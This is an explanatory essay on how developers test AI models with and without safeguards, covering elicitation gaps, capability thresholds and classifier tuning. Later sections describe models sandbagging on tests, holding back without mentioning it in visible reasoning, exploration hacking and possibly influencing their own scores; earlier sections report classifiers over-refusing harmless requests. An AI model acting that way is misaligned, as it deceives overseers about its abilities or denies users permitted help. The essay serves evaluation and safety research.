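# Testing AI Models Before and After Safeguards: What Each Result Certifies

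## Two measurements of the same model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models. The knowledge that makes a model useful to a chemist or a network engineer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so these companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release. They also add safeguards, which are measures that keep people from using those abilities, such as training the model to decline certain requests, filtering, restricting access and monitoring.

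Developers can measure a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, which gives its unmitigated capability, or with the safeguards on, as customers use it, which gives the post-safeguard result. The two results can differ widely for the same model, and both can be correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, reports that the model has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any the company had released. It also reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the configuration on general sale. A jailbreak is a way of wording or structuring requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The first finding describes what the model can do, while the second describes how hard testers found it to make the public version do it.

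### The layers of a deployed system

A person using a chat product interacts with a model and several pieces of software around it. Developers typically combine safeguards as complementary layers, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each layer needs a different test.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, in which training has stored everything the model can do. Tests of the model itself measure capability, either by asking it expert questions or by giving it a task with a checkable outcome. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, spent five months building a simulated company network for this purpose and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks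 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested the model without the public version's cyber guardrails.

Next comes refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further to decline dangerous requests. Because this changes the weights, every copy of them includes its effect. Testers measure how often the model declines harmful requests and how often it declines harmless ones by mistake. Improving one rate often worsens the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent doing multi-step work on a computer, without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

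Developers pair a model with classifiers, smaller models that read requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the first Fable model, explains that a less capable model would answer queries on some topics instead. Anthropic had tuned these safeguards "conservatively", so they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. By November, Anthropic had reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and called the new safeguards equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

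A classifier has an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output, and a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it blocks. The classifier scores each text, and the system blocks those that score above a cutoff the developer chooses, so both rates depend on the cutoff. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a classifier can rank hostile prompts correctly on average and still score many of them below a cutoff high enough to avoid blocking ordinary users. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 harmless prompts. The undefended model refused 8% of them. With a guard model in front, 26% went unanswered, and adding an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised this to 39%, although the instruction itself blocked nothing.

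Access limits determine who gets which version of a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme. Evaluating this safeguard requires checking how well applicants are vetted, which the model's test scores don't measure. Monitoring works largely after the event. OpenAI's September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside refusals and classifiers. To find out whether monitoring works, a developer has to measure how much misuse it catches and how soon, which a count of blocked replies doesn't show.

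### Routes to the model

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, precisely defines the two measurements. A "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing and performs about as well as the released model, or better, in uncontroversial subjects. Developers often train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, so such a version may not exist. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only model, which follows requests without refusing, specially for the test. Testing a pre-mitigation model shows how much harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. A "post-mitigation" model has refusal training, filters or both, and testing it shows how much harm an adversary could do through the restricted product.

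Both measurements are lower bounds. Testers may miss prompts or tools that would have improved the model's performance, so its true capability may exceed the measured one. Attackers also keep inventing jailbreaks, so the product may allow more harm than the testers managed to cause.

Unrestricted access and the public product are only two of the ways in which someone can reach a model. A sum over all of them gives the overall risk:

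$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \;=\; \sum_{r} p_r \cdot h(c_r)
$$

Here $r$ indexes the routes, $p_r$ is the probability that route $r$ is open to someone who would misuse the model, $c_r$ is the capability available on that route, and $h(c_r)$ is the expected harm from such a person with that capability. The sum holds even if the routes are not independent, as long as each harm is counted under only one route.

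For the public product, $p_r$ is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A company opens another route if it lets customers fine-tune its model, or train it further on their own data. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, Google allowed this for Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the data. Vetted customers with the permissive version and the developer's own staff have a route by design. Thieves may take the weights, or a developer may publish them, in which case $p_r$ is 1 and the filters no longer apply. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that neither access rules nor controls on inputs and outputs can constrain people who hold the weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a further route, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first and obtains similar capabilities without the protections.

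A post-safeguard result is evidence about $p_r$ on one of these routes, the safeguarded product. Unmitigated capability affects $c_r on every route, including the product once a jailbreak succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that full capability would cause 100 units of harm, the chance of a successful jailbreak is 10%, the chance of theft is 2%, and there is no other route. Expected harm is 10 + 2 = 12. If better safeguards cut the jailbreak chance to 1%, the total falls to 3. Another tenfold cut, which would look just as large in a safeguard test, lowers the total only to 2.1, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from theft.

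Google's safety framework uses the same two quantities together. Under the framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessors should consider the scope of the deployment and the "likelihood and consequences" of both misuse and mitigation failure. Developers also emphasize different protections depending on how a model is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prioritizes containment in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access.

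### Four combinations

Bowen and colleagues combine the two measurements, classifying a model's capability as dangerous or not and its refusals as strong or weak. The combination has consequences both for release through an interface that the developer controls and for release as open weights that anyone can download, run and change.

| | Strong refusals | Weak refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Interface: likely safe. Open weights: likely safe, since the model stays harmless even if someone removes the safeguards. | Release may still be safe, but the developer needs stronger safeguards before its next, more capable model. |
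| **Dangerous capability found** | Interface: may be safe, with restrictions, secure weights and very reliable safeguards before any fine-tuning service. Open weights: unsafe. | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve. |

The columns hardly matter for open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards on such models are much easier to remove, and Bowen and colleagues measured the effect by training helpful-only versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from refusing 85% of the requests in a standard set of harmful prompts to refusing 6%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry stayed at 64%. Refusal training had changed which requests the model answered without removing its knowledge, so anyone deciding whether to publish weights has to look at the capability row.

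To illustrate the grid, the group placed four models of the time in it: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured capability with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a benchmark of chemistry knowledge that could contribute to a weapon. The questions were worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's two models answered 70 to 75% correctly, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. To measure refusals, the group had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that an attacker might send, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and used another model to grade the replies. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of these requests, and the other three models with 10 to 15%.

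If 60% accuracy is the threshold for dangerous capability, o1 has dangerous capability and strong refusals, which supports releasing it through an interface and investing heavily in protecting its weights. GPT-4o has dangerous capability and weak refusals, and should not be sold without better safeguards. Claude and Gemini fall in the safest category, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that they might be safe even as open-weight models. If the threshold is 80%, no model counts as dangerous, though GPT-4o's readiness to comply is still a concern for its successors. The group's later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls both the 60% threshold and a 20% threshold for compliance arbitrary.

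All four models are now long out of date, but the example's weaknesses recur in newer tests. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured capability through the safeguarded products, which makes the scores lower bounds. Lower bounds are enough to support the finding that o1 and GPT-4o exceed 60%, but they cannot establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 55%, is below that threshold. To account for this, Bowen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers leave a safety margin.

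The compliance figures come from only 39 requests. If a model complied with 5 of them, or 13%, the usual 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 6% to 27%, which includes the 20% line. GPT-4o's 50% is clearly worse than that line, but little else in the ranking is certain. The requests were also plain questions with no jailbreak attempts, so the test measured whether the models refuse when asked directly. A determined attacker would try other methods too.

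### Is one convincing result enough?

Bowen and colleagues consider an objection based on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On this view, testing exists to support one such argument and can stop when one succeeds. A developer can show either that the model lacks dangerous capability even without safeguards or that the safeguarded model reliably refuses. Company practice in early 2025 was similar. Anthropic reported capability tests on "low-refusal" versions of its models and no post-safeguard results, while Google reported only post-safeguard results for Gemini 1.5. Of the developers surveyed, only OpenAI, for o1, gave detailed figures for both.

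They reply that test results should also inform strategy. Refusal tests on a harmless model show the developer whether its safeguards will be ready when a harmful one arrives, and capability tests on a well-guarded model show everyone how bad things get if the safeguards fail. This is a good reason to do both, but they partly concede the objection, since a developer could accept all of it and still hold that one result is enough to decide whether to release the current model.

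The sum over routes shows that the two arguments are not interchangeable. If a model lacks dangerous capability, every term in the sum is small, no matter who obtains the model or how. Reliable refusal shrinks only one term. A sound demonstration of inability can therefore justify a release decision by itself, but a demonstration of refusal can do so only if the developer also shows that the other routes are closed.

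Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities, at least in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level of its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A company that sells such a model to the public relies on its safeguards, and the post-safeguard result is the evidence that those safeguards work.

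That result is rarely the first one the developer obtained. Developers usually test, find failures, adjust the safeguards and test again. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, relays a recent example from OpenAI's own system card. The company saw that its two new models had become easier to jailbreak, then moved the line at which they refuse high-risk requests. Adjusting a safeguard after a bad test is sensible, and releasing the model unadjusted would be worse. But the adjustment may have made the safeguards robust enough to stop attacks nobody has tried yet, or it may have fitted them to the attacks in the test and barely improved protection against others. A better score on the same test is compatible with both explanations, so the value of a post-safeguard result depends on how well the two can be told apart.

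## Testing a model without its safeguards, and why the score is not the ceiling

A developer has to find out what a model could do without safeguards before deciding how strong those safeguards must be. If the developer underestimates the model, it may release the model with light safeguards, and a good score on a test of those safeguards won't reveal the mistake.

### Making a helpful-only version

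A developer can make a helpful-only model either by leaving out the training that teaches refusal or by taking a model that already refuses and training it to comply.

Testers need the helpful-only version because a refusal and a failure can look the same in a score. In July 2026, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 on a simulated influence campaign, a covert effort to sway public opinion. The fully trained model refused, which alone would not have shown whether it lacked the skill. The helpful-only version performed well below the level needed to run such an operation on its own. Developers can also use helpful-only versions to compare skill across models. Anthropic found the helpful-only Opus 5.5 more capable on this kind of campaign than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

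Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, as it changes during training. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported testing several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the release candidate. Some did better on weapons questions, others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic counted the highest score that any of them reached. This is a cautious choice, because the maximum of several noisy scores tends to be a little higher than what any one snapshot can reliably do. But using the highest score can't correct for a weakness that all the snapshots share, such as a poor set of tools.

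Anthropic ran different tests on different versions of Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos has fewer filters than Fable but still refuses some requests, so human experts worked mostly with an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic also used that snapshot for several automated scores on known biological weapons, but ran the automated tests of new biological design on the final model. A summary in the same card states that all of these evaluations ran on the final snapshot, so someone who read only the summary would attribute several scores to the wrong version.

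When developers test an earlier snapshot in place of the released model, they don't always check how closely the two match. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar. If a model improves between the snapshot and the release, the weapons tests miss the gain. The snapshot can also be stronger than the released model. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one.

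### From a score to a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so testers choose substitute tasks, decide what score would be notable, and use the scores to argue whether the model has reached the threshold.

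Mythos 5.1 exceeded two of the thresholds Anthropic set for CB-1. On two long virology planning tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. It fell well short of the threshold on a DNA fragment design test that Anthropic plans to retire because the company doubts the results predict biological success. Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and applied the corresponding protections.

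The decision on CB-2 relied more on human judgment. Experts worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, misjudged the reliability of its own technical claims and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

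For Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that specialist teams wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy made the decision. Test scores could no longer settle whether the model had reached the threshold then in force for automating AI research, because it had roughly reached the levels below which Anthropic could have ruled the ability out. The company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, although some thought that it could with powerful enough software around it.

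Outside reviewers have long complained that developers don't explain how they get from a score to a decision about a threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests, and that OpenAI never explained why this left o3 below its threshold. He also noted that Google DeepMind had published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores. Anthropic's 2026 cards do better, with human baselines and stated levels of concern, but there is still no published score that would decide whether a model has reached CB-2. Graders of one biology exercise estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi, who agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2,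 asks what number would have been enough to reach it.

### The elicitation gap

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The developer picks the measure, builds a safer task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can out of the model on that task (elicitation), and extrapolates to the original harm.

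A raw test score is not an upper bound. Let $S$ be the measured score and $C$ the best score that someone who matters, such as a skilled attacker, could get from the same model on the same task. The elicitation gap is

$$
G = C - S
$$

and a developer knows $S$ but not $C$. The score is a floor unless the answers to a test have leaked into the training data, in which case a model can score above its real ability by remembering them. Anthropic removes leaked material where it can, and for some biology tests it uses unpublished sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics.

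The size of the gap has varied widely. The table combines cases that Stein-Perlman collected in 2025 with figures that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta model, one set of cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind model, its one AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Google DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |
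| Claude Sonnet 3.6, part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic got the lower score, METR the higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an automated AI research test | standard score | over twice as high | Anthropic used an experimental scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 81.4% | Anthropic changed the prompt |

Meta cited its model's low cyber scores as evidence that the model was not dangerous. The model did turn out to lack dangerous cyber capabilities, but the scores gave no support for that conclusion.

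RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning. Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7, the successor to Sonnet 3.6, on the same part of RE-Bench, and it scored 0.24. Anthropic's scores for the two models differed by 0.03, while Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30. Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, although other differences in the set-up could account for some of the gap.

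The models in these 2025 cases are now far behind current ones, but the same problem appeared with Opus 4.6. Its result doubled with a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task). Anthropic found this scaffold before release and published the result, which let the decision-makers take it into account.

### Prompts, people and attempts

Small choices can move a score across a threshold. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the virology planning tasks, just below the notable level, while two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn marks, not to the model knowing less. When Anthropic updated its virology question test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Giving a model more resources doesn't always raise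 its score. On MCP-Atlas, a capability benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at its maximum effort setting and 62.7% one setting lower.

These effects are small, and Anthropic dismisses most of them for that reason. The people using the model matter more. In the Mythos 5 exercises, experts got more out of the model the more they knew and the better they were at prompting it. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, Anthropic's own science fellows had to use their expertise to frame questions that drew out useful information. If one chemist gives the model 0 while two colleagues rate it as a specialist, the 0 may reflect how that chemist worked as much as what the model can do. Averaging such ratings would be a mistake if the worry is a skilled attacker, who would resemble the best user on the panel.

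Anthropic also thinks that better prompting and software would probably reduce Mythos 5's invented citations and its tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions. It based its judgment that the model fell short of CB-2 on two other weaknesses, poor open-ended ideas and poor recovery from serious errors. But its chemistry testers reported that the model had difficulty producing new approaches "without specialized prompting", which suggests that the quality of its ideas also depends partly on how the user prompts it.

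The number of attempts has a larger and more predictable effect. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$
1 - (1-p)^k
$$

If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each one has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. Anthropic once planned to give models 10 tries at AI research tasks and count any success as a pass, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate a great deal. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, both Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing only one attempt at such tasks.

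Published scores still differ in how many attempts they allow. Anthropic reported about 100% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts, and 66% on CyberGym, another cyber test, with one. If one success in 30 attempts counts as solving a task, a model that succeeds on only one try in seven at every Cybench task would score 99%. The number of attempts that fits the risk depends on how easily an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once and can run the model again. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks and scarce materials to learn that it failed, so extra attempts add less.

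More time and access to earlier work can also raise a model's score. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a biological design task, first with two hours of tool use, then with 24 hours, twice as much text, and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in the second condition, and a patient attacker would have similar advantages.

### Training for the task

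An attacker with access to a model's weights, or to a fine-tuning service, can train the model on a dangerous task instead of only prompting it. Testing a general helpful-only model misses any capability this training would add. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, reported that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. A commenter whose team helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 recalled everyone agreeing then that fine-tuning would come eventually, but it still wasn't the norm almost three years later.

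OpenAI did a study of this kind, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025), before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might. For biology, they gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The trained models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below the High level of its framework in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the capabilities available from open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

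This is much stronger evidence than a prompted test, because the testers seriously tried to produce the worst case. It still depends on their training methods and effort, so it limits what attackers with similar means could do better than what later attackers with better methods could do. Also, a model weaker than o3 is safe by this standard only if o3 itself lacked dangerous biological capability. OpenAI's published evidence for that was the same results Stein-Perlman had found unconvincing about two months earlier. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats.

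People also develop better scaffolds and training methods after release, so $C$ can grow while the published $S$ stays the same. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can repeat its tests as methods improve and tighten the safeguards if the score rises. Redwood Research recommends this because no test team can anticipate everything the machine learning community will later discover.

### What compliance training changes

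A helpful-only model is made with extra or altered training, which can change more than how often it refuses. The helpful-only versions of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

Compliance training may also have affected the threshold decision. Testers of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found that it offered overoptimistic plans, reassured users that practical obstacles weren't a problem until they challenged it, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults outside the helpful-only version too, but wrote that they may be more pronounced in the version its testers used. Poor calibration and weak ideas are among its reasons for placing the model below CB-2. To the extent that compliance training caused them, Anthropic counted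 a flaw of the test version as a limit of the released model. Measuring this effect would require running the same human exercises on both versions, which the final model's refusals make hard.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour more broadly. In 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began to express a wish to harm people when asked unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 240 test questions, up from 8 in the original. Only two of the models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect consistently across repeated training runs. The models mastered the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping the training earlier might avoid it.

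Writing insecure code is different from complying with requests, and 12 models is a small sample, so this is indirect evidence about helpful-only training. But developers most need to test the largest models. A model that became deceptive while being prepared for a test could also do badly on purpose.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) examined whether testers can overcome it. The researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Training on one locked skill could unlock others, even those locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when testers could grade answers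 but not demonstrate good ones. Fine-tuning became unreliable when the demonstrations were worse than the model's hidden ability.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij, Teoh and colleagues made the hidden skills harder to recover by training some models so that the internal processing behind a skill broke down without the password. Prompting still recovered these models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. Only fine-tuning recovered their ability to write code. A developer who relies on prompting alone might therefore measure a model's ability correctly on multiple-choice questions but badly underestimate it on a practical task.

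Both experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made to underperform, so they left open whether a model would do so unprompted. Redwood Research judged that the models of its time were barely capable of the necessary reasoning, but that judgment is now dated. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, Help Net Security reported, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Suspecting a test is different from failing it on purpose, but a model has to recognise tests before it can underperform only on them.

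Developers look for sandbagging mainly by reading what a model writes while it works. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained snapshots, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them for refusals, deliberate errors, low helpfulness and signs that the model had considered any of these. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports Anthropic's view that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning, but doubts that this will stay true. The method fails if a model can hold back without writing about it, and sandbagging would do the most harm in that case.

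Anthropic disclosed a related weakness in the same release. Its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it. The company found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model and considered the risk insignificant, but a model with such goals could have influenced its own scores.

### When elicitation does bound the risk

Redwood Research describes conditions under which a developer can treat its best score as a ceiling after all. The conditions depend on whether the danger comes from a person who gets more out of the model than the testers did, or from the model behaving differently outside the test.

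When the attackers are human, a red team can stand in for them. If the team has at least as much skill, labour and information as the attackers, its best result is an upper bound on theirs. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors representing terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people and more skill than those terrorists. Both sides can read about better techniques once they are published, so the team keeps up as long as it repeats the test.

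The comparison fails when attackers have more resources than the testers. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5 on new chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The trial gives good evidence of what a small group could do, but little about a state weapons programme with hundreds of specialists. The comparison also fails for models with published weights, because the testers would have to outperform everyone who will ever work on the model.

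A model that behaves differently outside the test is a harder problem, because more testers won't necessarily help. If a helpful-only model has leftover habits that lower its scores, helpful-only training probably removes the ones that appear during that training. An aversion to harm will show up on almost any dangerous request, so training on a few such requests should remove most of it, though the residual refusals in the Mythos models suggest that some can survive. Sandbagging may be much narrower. A model might underperform only on the few tests that matter most, and training on other tasks would then not remove that behavior.

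A developer can argue that a model is unlikely to be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Signs of this include the model failing to work out a sandbagging strategy when asked, scores that follow the trend from earlier models, and a normal pattern of mistakes, with more errors on hard questions than on easy ones. Holding back on a few tasks would cause an unusual dip in those scores, while holding back on many would make the model less useful, which the developer would notice and train out. This reasoning is persuasive for coding, where people have a good idea of how well the model should do. It is much weaker for an ability such as fooling the probes that developers use to monitor a model's internal activity, because nobody knows what score to expect.

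The alternative is to train the sandbagging away on the dangerous task itself. Among other conditions, this requires the training tasks to include ones on which the model would hold back. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If colluding with other models is one of the test tasks and the model does badly at it, the developer can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, since it may be holding back on that task alone.

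The training also has to penalise underperformance, which requires people who can demonstrate a better performance or at least recognise one. They may be unable to do either if the model is better than they are or works in ways they wouldn't think of. AI agents on RE-Bench, for instance, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to imitate people might have made them worse.

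Even a good training signal may fail to change the model. Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model tries, so it can't reinforce promising strategies that the model avoids, a problem researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood thinks testers could often defeat it by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them. It is less confident that training can remove sandbagging that happens rarely, since an occasional lapse hardly affects the training signal. Rare sandbagging matters when a single success on any of many tasks would be dangerous.

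Redwood considers stress tests like the password experiments the strongest evidence that elicitation works, but notes two limits. Researchers built the weakness into those models, and a naturally occurring one might respond differently to training, although testing several varied examples would make this less worrying. The tests also only confirm that elicitation can recover an ability the researchers had already seen, so they can't reveal one that nobody has managed to draw out.

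### Safety margins

Since elicitation rarely recovers everything, the practical answer is the safety margin that Bowen and colleagues recommended. If $T$ is the score at which a model would count as dangerous, the developer treats it as safe only if

$$
S + m < T
$$

where $m$ is the margin. This works whenever $m$ is at least as large as the gap $G$. Redwood accepts imperfect elicitation on this condition.

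The objection is that no one knows how large $m$ should be. In the cases in the table, better elicitation multiplied the score by between 1.01 and 20. If the dangerous level is 0.80, a model must score below 0.40 to allow for a doubling and below 0.16 to allow for a factor of five. Allowing for the factor of 20 in the Meta case would require a score below 0.04, and almost any useful model would fail. The cases are also a poor sample. Stein-Perlman describes his examples as cherry-picked, so they probably exaggerate the typical gap, but they also leave out gaps that nobody has discovered.

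A developer can estimate the margin by testing one model twice, first with little effort and then with the best prompts, tools and task-specific training available. The difference between the scores measures at least part of $G$. Applying it to the next model assumes that model will respond to the same methods to the same degree, and this assumption gets weaker as models gain new ways of working. Even so, a margin based on some measurement is better than none, and it would have prevented Meta's inference.

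Developers sometimes leave little margin when they judge that a model is below a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of the company's AI research for a sustained period. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi. The estimate was for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2 but reasonably close to it in capability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that the company could not be confident of this given such an estimate.

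A margin is also useless once a model gets nearly everything right. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had done so well on Anthropic's cyber tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to track progress. A developer in this position can assume that the model has the dangerous capability and protect it accordingly. Anthropic does this for CB-1, and says it may spend less time judging whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. The elicitation gap then matters much less for that threshold. It still matters for CB-2, which Anthropic argues its models have not reached. Anthropic called that judgment much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it put new biology classifiers on the public version, Fable 5, even though it believed the model was below the threshold.

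## How safeguards are tuned until the system passes

Developers test and adjust their safeguards in rounds until the system is good enough to release. Earlier test results affect every step of a round.

| Step | What the developer does | How it uses earlier test results |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes rules for what to block and what to allow | Redraws rules that let harm through or blocked too many ordinary users |
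| Examples | Collects or generates harmful and harmless requests | Adds attacks that worked against the last version |
| Training | Trains the model to refuse and the classifiers to flag | Retrains on the enlarged set of examples |
| Cutoff | Chooses the score above which the system blocks | Moves the cutoff after seeing both error rates |
| Attack | Has people and programs try to get past the safeguards | Repeats old attacks to check that they now fail |
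| Decision | Releases the system or starts another round | Compares the latest score with what it will accept |

### From a policy to a classifier

Before training a classifier, developers must decide what it should block. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and developing exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it can better control who has access. Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence, and the classifiers allow many of them but block a large fraction. Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, should pass.

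One of these lines depends on other companies' models. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and it treats the rest as low-risk. So when a competitor releases a model that is better at finding bugs, some requests move into the low-risk group even though Fable hasn't changed.

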